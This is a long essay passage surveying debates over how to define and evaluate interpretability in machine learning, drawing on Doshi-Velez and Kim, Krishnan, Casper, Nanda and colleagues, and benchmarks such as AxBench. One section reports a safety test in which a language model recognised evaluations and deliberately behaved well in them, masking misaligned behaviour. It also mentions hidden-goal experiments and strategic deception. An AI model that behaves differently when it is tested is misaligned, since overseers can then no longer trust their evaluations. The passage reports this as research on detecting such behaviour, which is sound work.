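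On this argument, the hospital can do without a general definition of interpretability, but it still needs an exact description of the test, including which doctors take part and what counts as catching a mistake. The result shows only that the winning method worked better for this purpose, not that it is more interpretable.

### A loose definition

Doshi-Velez and Kim adapt a dictionary definition of interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". The words "explain" and "understandable" are also hard to define, and they admit that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". They propose using data to derive operational definitions, which define a thing by how it is measured.

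Doshi-Velez and Kim still objected to the vagueness of two habits in the field. Some researchers showed that a system was useful in an application and concluded that it must be somehow interpretable. Others declared a class of models, such as rule lists, interpretable and then wrote algorithms to find the best model in that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought both habits relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They found this reasonable as a first check, since humans are the right judges of what humans understand. But it can't be used to determine whether a model that uses few features is more interpretable than one that compares each case with a few typical examples, or whether all applications have the same needs. They wrote that to make progress, researchers must "formalize these notions and make them evidence-based".

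Doshi-Velez had made a similar point in a 2016 talk, *Why Interpretability*, based on joint work with Kim. She said the desire for interpretability was as vague as a desire for "good predictions". Both are sensible to want, but neither can guide an evaluation until someone turns it into concrete needs. For predictions, these include high average performance on new data, high sensitivity (the share of sick patients a test detects) and high specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). A doctor screening for a dangerous disease may care most about sensitivity, while one deciding on risky surgery may care more about specificity. Both can get what they need without agreeing on what "good" means. Doshi-Velez wanted to split interpretability into concrete objectives in the same way, each with its own kind of evaluation.

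This is close to Haufe and colleagues' proposal, and the disagreement is mostly about order. Haufe's group wants the formal criterion first, whereas Doshi-Velez and Kim expect to learn from experiments which criteria are worth writing down.

### Incompleteness

Doshi-Velez and Kim support the first premise with an account of why people need explanations. Many systems, such as ad servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, don't need them, either because mistakes do little harm or because people have studied and used the system enough to trust it despite its imperfections.

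Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the need for explanation comes from incompleteness in the formalisation of a problem, meaning that the mathematical version leaves out something that matters. Lipton had said much the same about the scores that models maximise in training. Doshi-Velez and Kim also distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and take it into account, whereas incompleteness creates a bias that nobody has measured.

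The X-ray aid could have both problems. If a scan shows only a faint shadow, the aid might put the chance of pneumonia at 60%. A doctor can work with this uncertainty as long as about 60% of such patients have pneumonia. But if the aid learned from a hospital where staff used a portable machine to X-ray the sickest patients in bed, it might treat the label that this machine prints on each scan as a sign of pneumonia. More data from the same hospital would strengthen the pattern, and the aid would still score well on that hospital's patients. A heatmap that highlights the label could alert a doctor to the problem. The conference tutorial *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Kim and Doshi-Velez, 2017) used a real example of this kind, the model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower-risk.

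Doshi-Velez and Kim describe several ways a problem can be incomplete. Scientists want knowledge but can't fully specify in advance what it would look like. Engineers can't list every situation in which a complex system might fail. A bank may want fair loan decisions without being able to write down every kind of unfairness. A system may also optimize a stand-in for the real goal, as when a clinical system controls cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will take their medicine. Finally, two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accuracy, may conflict, and people may have to decide case by case.

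In these situations, explanations are one way to make the effects of the gap visible. If researchers can close the gap, they may not need explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that work on fairness and privacy flourished once researchers had formal criteria for them, "without the need for interpretability".

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how closely they resemble the real use of the system.

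Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on the real task. For the X-ray aid, radiologists would use it to diagnose patients, and the tester would measure how accurate their diagnoses were or how many of the aid's errors they caught. To save time, the experts can do a shorter version of the task, such as reading stored scans. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the results with those from explanations written by humans. If a colleague's notes help radiologists catch eight errors in ten and the aid's explanations help them catch five, the aid's explanations could clearly be better. This level of evaluation takes the most effort, because it requires specialists' time and careful experimental design, but it tests the system directly on the job it was built for.

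Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 radiologists in the US to diagnose 20 real cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked alone. The others saw output from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The list brought no clear benefit, and radiologists who saw it usually followed its first suggestion even when that was wrong.

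The explanations may not account for all of the improvement. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis and 65% for the first item on its list. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect, although it still did best in a separate analysis that adjusted for correctness. This may not matter to a hospital choosing between the formats, because it would get the diagnosis and the explanation together, but it makes it harder for a researcher to tell whether the explanation itself helped.

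Human-grounded evaluation replaces the real task with a simpler one that keeps its essence, so that laypeople can take part. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three kinds of experiment. In a forced choice, a participant sees two explanations of the same result and picks the better one. In forward simulation, a participant sees an X-ray and an explanation and predicts what the aid will output, whether or not that output is correct. A participant who understands that the aid relies on the portable machine's label will predict "pneumonia" whenever the label appears. In counterfactual simulation, the participant also sees the output and says what would have to change to reverse it, such as cropping out the label. Forward simulation tests simulatability, and researchers have used it often, including in well-known experiments on a model that predicted apartment prices.

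These experiments are much cheaper. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) puts the cost of testing one method in one scenario at about $50, using online participants. The experiments can also isolate one factor, such as a time limit. But simplifying the task may remove the part that mattered. Laypeople might choose the tidier of two heatmaps even if it doesn't help radiologists. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which Doshi-Velez co-wrote, points out that people who make decisions with an AI system need to know when not to rely on it, and that forward simulation does not test this.

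In functionally grounded evaluation, a computer, rather than a person, scores each explanation using a formal proxy. If the X-ray aid were a decision tree, the proxy could be the depth of the tree, with shallower trees scoring better. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, a textbook chapter, adds the condition that the shallower tree should not predict much worse. A tester can score thousands of explanations this way without recruiting anyone or asking an ethics board for approval. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this level is most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the type of model. It may also suit immature methods and cases where experimenting on people would be unethical.

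The levels of evaluation further from real use need support from the levels closer to it. A tree's depth is evidence of its value to doctors only once someone has shown that people follow shallow trees more easily, and that following the tree helps doctors catch its mistakes. The first claim requires a human-grounded experiment and the second an application-grounded one. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples, a researcher can claim progress by making an interpretable type of model more accurate, but only by assuming that earlier experiments have shown that people can interpret it. Whether the popular proxies have this support is a separate question.

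The cheapest level of evaluation therefore most needs a formal definition, because a computer can only score what someone has defined exactly, while the most expensive level needs only a task. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept formal definitions of interpretability but want experiments to justify them.

They also ask researchers to match the test to the claim. Researchers who claim their method helps doctors should test it with doctors, or at least with people doing a closely related task. If they claim only that their algorithm finds sparser models, they can rely on a formal score.

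### A matrix of tasks and methods

Doshi-Velez and Kim propose building a large matrix to find out what interpretability consists of. Each row is a real task, each column is a method, and each entry is how well people did the task with that method. One entry might be how well a decision tree less than four levels deep helps doctors identify pneumonia in American patients under 30. A computer would then use matrix factorisation to search for a few hidden quantities that account for the entries. Recommendation systems use the same technique to guess what films someone will like from other people's ratings.

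Each entry in the invented matrix below is the number of percentage points by which a type of explanation improves people's performance compared with having no explanation.

| Invented task | Three-line reason for this case | One-page summary of the model | Complete rules of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor checks one X-ray result in two minutes | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Moderator judges one online post in one minute | 6 | 4 | 0 |
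| Biologist looks for patterns in gene data over a week | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Auditor checks the X-ray aid for bias over three days | 3 | 5 | 9 |

Two numbers for each task and two for each method are enough to reproduce the matrix. The doctor's task gets (3, 0), the moderator's (2, 0), the biologist's (0, 4) and the auditor's (1, 3). Among the methods, the three-line reason gets (3, 0), the summary (2, 1) and the complete rules (0, 3). To find an entry, multiply the task's first number by the method's first number, do the same with their second numbers, and add the results. For the auditor's task with the summary, this gives 1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 5.

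A researcher might guess that a task's first number represents the need to read quickly and that its second represents the need to know how the whole model behaves. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect both needs to matter. For tasks, they also suggest considering the user's expertise, and where and how severely the problem's formalisation is incomplete. For methods, they suggest considering the basic units of the explanation (for example, pixels or familiar concepts such as "neurological disorder"), the number of units, how the units combine, and how well people understand any measures of uncertainty.

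Researchers could use the numbers to predict results they had not yet observed. Suppose a loan officer improves by 3 points with a three-line reason and by 6 points with the complete rules. The loan officer's numbers must then be (1, 2), so the predicted improvement with the summary is 4 points. The larger the matrix, the more experiments researchers could skip. With 100 tasks and 50 methods, they could use 300 numbers to predict the results of 5,000 experiments, if two numbers for each task and each method were still enough.

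The matrix could also show whether "interpretability" refers to a single property. If one positive number per task and one per method were enough to account for the matrix, every task would rank the methods in the same order, and that order could reasonably be called interpretability. In the invented matrix, the doctor's ranking is the reverse of the biologist's, so a definition based on this matrix would have to describe at least two properties.

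However, factorisation doesn't show what the properties are. Replacing each task's two numbers with their sum and difference, and each method's with half their sum and half their difference, gives exactly the same matrix. Each task's first number would then look like a general need for explanation, not a need for speed. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect researchers to propose meanings for the hidden quantities and then test them with cheaper experiments. For instance, a researcher could give the doctor an hour instead of two minutes and see whether the complete rules become useful.

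### How much of the matrix exists

Doshi-Velez and Kim warned that the matrix would be expensive to fill because every entry requires a test in a real application, and most of it is still empty.

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) searched 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI and identified 128, or 0.7%, that tested a method on people. This share is probably much too low, because a paper counted only if its title or abstract contained a phrase like "user evaluation". Moshkovitz and colleagues' figure for conference papers is 11%, and an older survey cited by Suh and colleagues found user studies in about one paper in five. Many of the 128 studies would also be of little use in the matrix, because thirteen didn't report how many people took part, some used only two or three experts, and many just asked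 participants whether they found the system explainable.

The three levels have lasted better. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) still uses them to classify evaluations.

Colin and colleagues came close to building a small matrix by testing six ways of making heatmaps on three image problems, with 1,150 participants in total. The first model told huskies from wolves from the background, such as snow. The second distinguished two families of plants by their leaves, and the third often confused two species of fox. Participants studied examples of each model's outputs, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted its outputs for new images without heatmaps. The scores below are their accuracy divided by that of participants who had trained without heatmaps, so 1.00 means no benefit. Asterisks mark statistically significant improvements.

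| Heatmap method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

The best method depended on the problem. Grad-CAM was well ahead for huskies and wolves but had no significant effect for leaves, where several methods scored about the same. No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect this is because a heatmap shows which parts of an image the model relies on but not what it detects there. Knowing that a model relies on the ears doesn't help much if the two species have similar ears.

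This still falls short of what Doshi-Velez and Kim described. The images and models varied, but the participants were always laypeople predicting the model's output. Colin and colleagues also started from a definition, calling a model interpretable if people can predict what it will do.

Other researchers have tried to make the matrix smaller. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024), which Doshi-Velez also co-wrote, calls it "impractical" to test every combination of explanation and task. It adds that comparing methods doesn't show why one performs best. For example, one earlier study found that LIME worked best for counterfactual simulation, while another found that a method based on typical examples did. The paper replaces the methods in the columns with properties of explanations, such as faithfulness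 and robustness, which is how little an explanation changes between similar inputs.

They first ran the experiments on simulated users, small decision trees trained to do each task with the help of the explanations. The simulations predicted 17 differences between types of explanation. The researchers then tested these on 156 people, using a game about treating sick aliens so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Seven of the 17 differences appeared, and none were reversed. As predicted, faithful explanations were best for detecting whether a decision relied on a forbidden feature. Among the better-performing half of participants, 13 differences appeared, including a clear advantage for robust explanations in counterfactual simulation. But each condition had only about ten people, and selecting the best performers afterwards makes the higher figure less convincing. Properties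 also may not shrink the matrix much, because a survey cited by Nofshin and colleagues lists over 100 mathematical versions of them.

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) used simulated users to screen explanation methods for three uses in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) compared this approach with a study of professional fraud analysts, and the results generally agreed. This is weak support for using simulated users, because the shared result was that three explanation methods made no detectable difference, and a small study can easily miss a real effect.

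*Explanation from Specification* (2020) treats finding out what users need as a separate task and uses the answers to guide the design of the algorithm. It does this without waiting for the matrix, so its approach is closer to starting with a definition.

### Objections to the premises

Lipton's observation that people want interpretability for different and sometimes conflicting reasons does little to weaken the first premise if testers choose one purpose at a time, but the choice can decide the result. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the game-theoretic method behind SHAP, using 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts. No version reliably improved the accuracy of decisions. Several made people more confident, and a different one came out as the clearest. These results would give a company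 reason to prefer some versions if it wanted confident analysts, but not if it wanted correct decisions.

The first premise also looks weak when people want understanding for its own sake, as scientists often do. Their goal is then almost the same as interpretability, and a tester has to decide how to measure understanding. Colin and colleagues reasonably measured it by prediction, but that choice amounts to adopting a definition.

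The incompleteness thesis is a problem for the second premise. If people need explanations because they can't fully state what they want, it's hard to see how a tester could score whether they got it. One way around this is to create a gap on purpose. A tester could train the X-ray aid to rely on the portable machine's label, without telling the radiologists, and count how many notice. This would show whether an explanation exposes that gap. It would be less informative about gaps nobody has thought of, which are a large part of why people want explanations.

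Testers can also observe the wrong thing. An earlier experiment with three fraud analysts found that explanations improved their accuracy, but half the transactions in its sample were fraudulent and it counted every mistake equally. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the study with the same analysts but used the real fraud rate of 15%. They also scored decisions by the revenue that mistakes would cost the shop, so an error on a $2,000 order counted much more than one on a $20 order. They found no evidence that the explanations added anything. They changed several other things, including the sample size, so it is unclear which change mattered most. Both studies used real experts and real transactions. The tester needed a more exact account of the task, and neither result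 depended on what "interpretable" means.

Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, question this conclusion. They ask how anyone can decide, without a satisfying definition, whether a new method explains models better, when there is no known correct explanation to compare it with. The reply is that testers can find out which method helps more without deciding which one explains better. Researchers who rely on this argument have to report their results narrowly. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), for example, concedes that its experiment measured only whether novices could tell from a ranked list of important features which of two models was more accurate.

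If the results are this narrow, researchers may not need the word "interpretability". The hospital can choose between heatmaps and lists by counting the mistakes that doctors catch with each, and calling the winner interpretable doesn't help it decide. Doshi-Velez and Kim's best argument for keeping the word is that people also need to predict which methods will work on new tasks, and that the dimensions of interpretability would help them do it. Too little of the matrix has been filled in to tell whether they are right.

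## The case for dropping the words and judging tools by results

In the hospital example, Doshi-Velez and Kim would compare heatmaps with lists of reasons, in the hope that enough such comparisons would eventually show what interpretability consists of. Some researchers would go further and drop the idea of interpretability as well as its definition. On their view, the hospital should also test measures that explain nothing, such as cropping the portable machine's label out of every scan, retraining the aid on X-rays from other hospitals, or having a second radiologist read the doubtful cases. If cropping prevents the most wrong diagnoses for the money, the hospital should crop, and it does not need to search the results for hidden dimensions of interpretability.

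### Krishnan's argument

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) challenges the widespread belief that machine learning has a "black box problem". She argues that interpretability and related concepts are too imprecise to help much, and that people can use algorithms responsibly without them.

The usual rough definition of an interpretable system is one that users can understand, but this leaves open what they should understand. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary of Krishnan's paper, lists three possibilities: the prediction itself, the inner workings that produced it, or the reasons that would justify it. Krishnan stresses the difference between causes and justifications. The path that signals take through a neural network causes its answer, but needn't correspond to any reason for thinking the answer correct. She compares this to asking someone why they gave an answer and hearing how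 their neurons are firing. Erasmus and colleagues would accept a full list of a network's weights as an explanation of its output. Krishnan could agree and still point out that the list wouldn't help a doctor who wants to know whether the diagnosis is justified.

Krishnan thinks the imprecision also undermines formal definitions. Suppose a researcher defines the interpretability of a rule list by the number of rules in it. To check this definition, we would have to compare it with what interpretability already means. Nobody has an adequate account of that, so she concludes that nobody can tell whether a technical feature captures it.

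This is a problem for Barbiero and colleagues' four mathematical conditions. It mostly doesn't affect Haufe and colleagues' criteria, because those answer specific questions and don't have to match a general concept. Krishnan's conclusion also seems too strong, since even a vague concept can rule out some definitions, such as one that counts a billion weights as easier to understand than three rules.

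The second half of Krishnan's argument doesn't depend on the first. People often want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination, and they may have other ways to achieve that. She says that focusing on interpretability "artificially constrains the solution space", because it treats one possible solution as if it were the problem.

In the hiring model from the discussion of suppressors, the weight on sex looks the same whether the model is correcting a distorted measure or using sex to predict performance. An employer could compare the scores of men and women who do the job equally well. If the scores match, the weight is probably a correction. This test is imperfect because the employer would have performance data only for the people it hired, but it addresses discrimination directly and doesn't require anyone to interpret the weight.

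Justification can also come from a track record. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Grote takes a similar view of medical AI in *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), arguing that opacity matters insofar as it stops a model from working on new patients or stops clinicians and machines from making good decisions together. He compares explainable AI with two alternatives, relying on evidence that a model is reliable and building interpretable models in the first place. Judging tools by results therefore doesn't rule out interpretability, which may turn out to be the best way to get good results.

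Krishnan recommends reformulating the discussion in terms of ends "where possible", and writes that her paper "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

### Alice, Bob and the gorillas

In *EIS II*, part of a series of posts on interpretability from an engineer's perspective, Casper (2023) agrees with Krishnan and goes somewhat further. He imagines two researchers trying to fix a real failure from 2015, when users found that Google's image-recognition software often labelled black people as gorillas.

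Alice is an expert in mechanistic interpretability. She finds neurons and weights that seem to be involved in detecting human and gorilla faces, and writes a paper with five types of evidence for her hypothesis about how they work. When another researcher edits the model as her hypothesis suggests, it classifies many gorillas as humans. Bob knows nothing about neural networks. He looks at the training data, notices a striking lack of black people, and suggests retraining the model on more representative data. This mostly fixes the problem without side effects.

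Casper made up the outcome, so the parable isn't evidence that checking the data usually works better than studying neurons. He claims only that mechanistic understanding isn't always the best approach. Bob also had an easy case. In a harder one, an engineer could look through thousands of X-rays without suspecting that the label in the corner mattered, and a heatmap might reveal that it did.

Google's real solution was cruder than Bob's. A reader commented on the post that, as of 2018, the software would not label anything as a gorilla. Anyone who judges tools by results still has to choose the right results, because this software would pass a test that counted only offensive labels, even though it could no longer recognise gorillas.

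Casper once drafted a definition that counts a method as an interpretability tool if it helps people predict or describe something new about a system. He still finds it acceptable but no longer cares about any particular definition, because he regards interpretability tools as "entirely fungible" with other ways of describing, evaluating and debugging models. An accuracy figure, an altered input that makes the model fail, a known bias in the dataset and a circuit of neurons are all facts about a model that may help someone do something with it.

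Casper objects to grading different classes of solutions "each on different curves". If researchers compare a new explanation method only with other explanation methods, it can rank first even when something simpler works better than all of them. Colin and colleagues compared six kinds of heatmap with no heatmap. By Casper's standard, we should also ask whether participants would have learned as much from a few more example images.

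### Pragmatic interpretability

Nanda and colleagues (2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, came to a similar view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* after years of trying to understand neural networks from the inside. Their earlier ambition was to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress with proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal and can be tested on current models. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first, including prompting the model or reading its chain of thought. They say this work is no longer really mechanistic interpretability, and that "Semantics are unimportant here."

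The change came partly from their experience with sparse autoencoders. At each point in its computation, a language model holds a long list of numbers, x. A sparse autoencoder translates x into a much longer list, z, in which almost every entry is zero, and then rebuilds x from z. In a typical version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

where x̂ is the rebuilt list, ‖z‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in z, and λ is the penalty for each one. Researchers hope that each entry of z will correspond to a concept that a person can name, such as baseball.

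The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed a model's internal activations with a given number of nonzero entries. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for the method to be useful. The team learned more by testing the autoencoders on tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built on these entries would hold up better on unfamiliar data, which was mostly false. The autoencoders also did poorly at making models forget things. They were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signs of whether a model knows facts about the person or thing under discussion, but the team decided that this use didn't justify the amount of work going into them.

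Nanda and colleagues' main example of success is a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's 2025 language model. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests and deliberately behaved well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern of internal activity associated with this awareness during the tests, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this pattern, which the researchers had derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

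Nanda and colleagues take this as evidence that people can work usefully on a model's internals while only partly understanding the model. But it also shows that results can mislead, since the original score was perfect. The 8% is also hard to interpret, because subtracting the pattern might have caused some of the bad behaviour as a side effect. Nanda and colleagues describe ruling this out as a core difficulty. Researchers needed at least a rough idea of what was happening inside the model to know what either number meant. Krishnan's alternatives, such as comparing outcomes between groups, are safer for systems that behave the same way whether or not someone is testing them.

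A proxy task can go wrong in the same way. Nanda and colleagues imagine a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could score very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception, so they advise researchers to keep looking for ways the task could diverge from the goal.

### Actionable interpretability

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose a standard for the whole field. They call research on explaining or analysing a model actionable if its insights guide actions toward a goal outside interpretability. An action is a decision that people would not have made without those insights. If Google's engineers would have retrained on better data anyway, Alice's analysis wouldn't count as having guided that decision.

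They measure actionability along two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely researchers specify the action, from "could inform safety research" to exact instructions. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action works. A detailed but untested proposal for training models more efficiently would be high on concreteness and low on validation. Methods for editing what a language model has learned are high on both. Some of these methods grew out of earlier research on how networks store information. That work scored low on both dimensions because it recommended no specific action.

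In their checklist, Orgad and colleagues ask researchers to start with a specific problem, identify who could act on the findings, and spell out what those people should do. Where possible, the researchers should then take those actions themselves and measure the effect, using large models and realistic data. To succeed, the method should beat ordinary ones such as prompting and fine-tuning (further training on examples), work across different models, and leave unrelated abilities intact. Its explanations should also be useful to the intended audience.

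The field is some way from meeting this standard. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who called them insufficiently actionable. Orgad and colleagues partly blame incentives, since a paper can be accepted for a new method without showing any use for it.

They keep more of the concept than Krishnan or Casper would. Their criteria for explanations that people use include understandability, and they test faithfulness by changing part of the model and checking that only the predicted behaviour changes. Someone still has to state which decision the insight is supposed to improve, and decision theory offers one way to do that.

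Barbiero and colleagues also ask for "actionable" interpretability. But they conclude that the field needs a formal definition, whereas Orgad and colleagues think it needs better criteria for success.

### A comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made the kind of comparison Casper wanted. It tested methods for steering, which means making a model bring a chosen concept into its answers. Interpretability researchers usually do this by altering the model's internal activity as it runs. For example, they might steer a model towards the Golden Gate Bridge by adding a vector that represents the bridge to that activity.

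Wu and colleagues tested two layers in each of two open-weight Google language models, with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from a public list of labels for sparse autoencoder features. Most of the rival methods could learn each concept from up to 144 example texts, half of which contained it.

In the detection test, each method scored new texts for the presence of a concept, including some deliberately difficult texts that used a related word in a different sense. The result is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than a text without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

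In the steering test, the models answered ordinary instructions. Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A model that keeps mentioning the bridge but doesn't answer the question therefore scores zero.

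| Method | How it works | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks a language model whether the concept is present, or tells it to include the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Learns a small change to the model's internal activity | Not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of extra parameters | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction in the internal activity for both tests | 0.938 | 0.543 |
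| Difference in means | Subtracts average activity without the concept from average activity with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Uses the entry labelled with the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | Trains a linear classifier on internal activity | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | Classifies a text by the words in it | 0.914 | Not tested |

Prompting was clearly the best way to steer. It scored about 1.07 on the larger model, where its lead over most methods was wider. Three methods that read the model's internal activity were slightly better than prompting at detection, but one of them, the linear probe, was nearly useless for steering. Even within one benchmark, a tool's value depended heavily on its use, as Krishnan and Casper would expect. Sparse autoencoders did badly at both tasks and were much worse at detection than simply counting words.

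Interpretability tools are also hard to separate from ordinary ones. Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as a fine-tuning baseline, but Orgad and colleagues say that findings from interpretability inspired this kind of fine-tuning. Someone choosing a tool has no reason to care whether interpretability research gets credit for it.

Wu and colleagues suspected that sparse autoencoders did poorly partly because of bad labels, since a computer had written the labels and often missed abstract concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by relabelling the entries with tags that people had put on their posts in 11 online question-and-answer forums. They kept the 50 best matches that passed their filters. With labels from several of the forums, sparse autoencoders steered about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, but they were still worse than prompting.

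This comparison favors sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen selected concepts that the autoencoder already seemed to represent well, and they took LoRA's score from the original benchmark instead of running it on the new concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, so they were probably easier. However, sparse autoencoders mostly closed the gap with prompting on the rating for including the concept, so bad labels do seem to explain a good part of the earlier failure.

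They also suggest that comparing other tools with prompting can seem unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. This doesn't matter to a company that just wants its chatbot to talk about baseball. But a researcher who wants to know whether an entry represents baseball can't find out by asking the model to mention baseball, whereas changing the entry and watching the output tests this directly. So AxBench gives good evidence about which tool to use for steering, but much weaker evidence about which tool helps people understand a model.

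### Young methods and curiosity

Judging tools by their immediate results may penalise methods that need time to develop. If researchers had abandoned sparse autoencoders after AxBench, they might never have learned how much the labels mattered. A reader of Casper's post made a similar point about early electric cars, which were worse than petrol cars in every respect except their potential. People judged them by a separate standard for years, and most are now impressed.

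I think this objection runs together two decisions, and separating them answers much of it.

A hospital choosing a tool should compare it with everything else available today. A funder deciding whether to support more research should also consider how much the tool might improve. Casper allows for this, since he says Alice's work could still lead to more useful insights later.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post criticising Nanda and colleagues' programme, raises a different worry. If interpretability research has to compete with methods that ignore a model's internals, the work that survives will be whatever performs well against them, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better. Nanda and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that a proxy task can test understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who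 didn't know the goal tried to discover it. Researchers can also predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from acting deceptively, and then try it.

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) replies to Nanda and colleagues with a story about Venetian glass. By 1600, the glassmakers of Murano were producing lenses for spectacles. In 1608, a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on the spyglass. Galileo built a better one the next year and showed the Venetian Senate ships that were still hours from being visible to the naked eye. The senators saw its military potential and doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, with no practical reason to do so, and saw moons orbiting Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar chance to investigate what thinking is, because researchers can take apart a second example of intelligence and inspect every calculation.

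The Galileo story supports open-ended research, but it is a weaker objection to the pragmatists than it first appears. Galileo had already tested his telescope on ships, and anyone could check what he had seen once the ships came into port. That gave people some reason to trust the telescope when he pointed it at things they couldn't visit. He also had a question in mind. When a reader objected that Galileo's curiosity wasn't idle, Bau agreed and revised the post to say more about the debate over whether the Earth orbits the Sun.

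Nanda and colleagues allow exploration but aim to limit it to about two weeks before looking for a task that could validate the findings. That would be a harsh limit for some research. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before inventing them. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Both could be right, in which case a field should do some exploratory and some incremental work. Orgad and colleagues say they don't disagree with Bau, and that not all research has to be actionable immediately.

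### When understanding is the goal

Krishnan's advice to focus on ends is harder to apply when the end is understanding. Bau thinks the most important purpose of interpretability is to expand human insight, so that people don't become more ignorant as AI becomes more capable. His example is AlphaZero, a chess program that plays better than any human. Researchers extracted new chess concepts from it and taught them to grandmasters. Orgad and colleagues count this as actionable too. Testers can measure success by whether the grandmasters play better, and improving the program would not be a substitute for that.

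Scientists may want to know how a network represents meaning without having a practical use in mind. Their claims can still yield predictions, such as how changing a certain part of the network would affect its output, and a tester can check these without deciding what "interpretability" means. Practical results are less helpful for deciding which scientific questions are worth asking.

People affected by a decision may also want reasons. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) looks for explanations that allow them to understand, discuss and possibly contest what an algorithm decided. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan applicant because the bank has recorded someone else's debt under her name. She would have been wronged even if the model were accurate on average and treated different groups fairly. If the aim is to correct such mistakes, the bank could test which kind of notice helps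 applicants find the most errors. A plain copy of their records might work better than any explanation of the model.

But the bank may still owe the applicant reasons when the records are correct and she can do nothing to change the decision. Pedeferri thinks people have a right to know how an algorithm reached a decision about them, and where the law grants such a right, its wording affects what the bank must provide. If the bank owes her reasons for their own sake, better data or a more accurate model won't meet that obligation. Neither will a record of signals passing through a network, which shows what caused the decision but not what justified it, so Krishnan's distinction between causes and justifications is still useful. A tester would still have to measure faithfulness (whether the bank gave its real reasons) and understanding (whether the applicant understood them).

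## Whether a property can be measured before it is defined

Nobody can directly observe how well an applicant understands a loan decision, but a tester can observe related things, such as whether the applicant answers questions about it correctly. Psychologists and social scientists have the same problem with intelligence and political ideology, and have developed methods for deciding when a number can be used to measure something that can't be observed directly.

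### Constructs and measurement error

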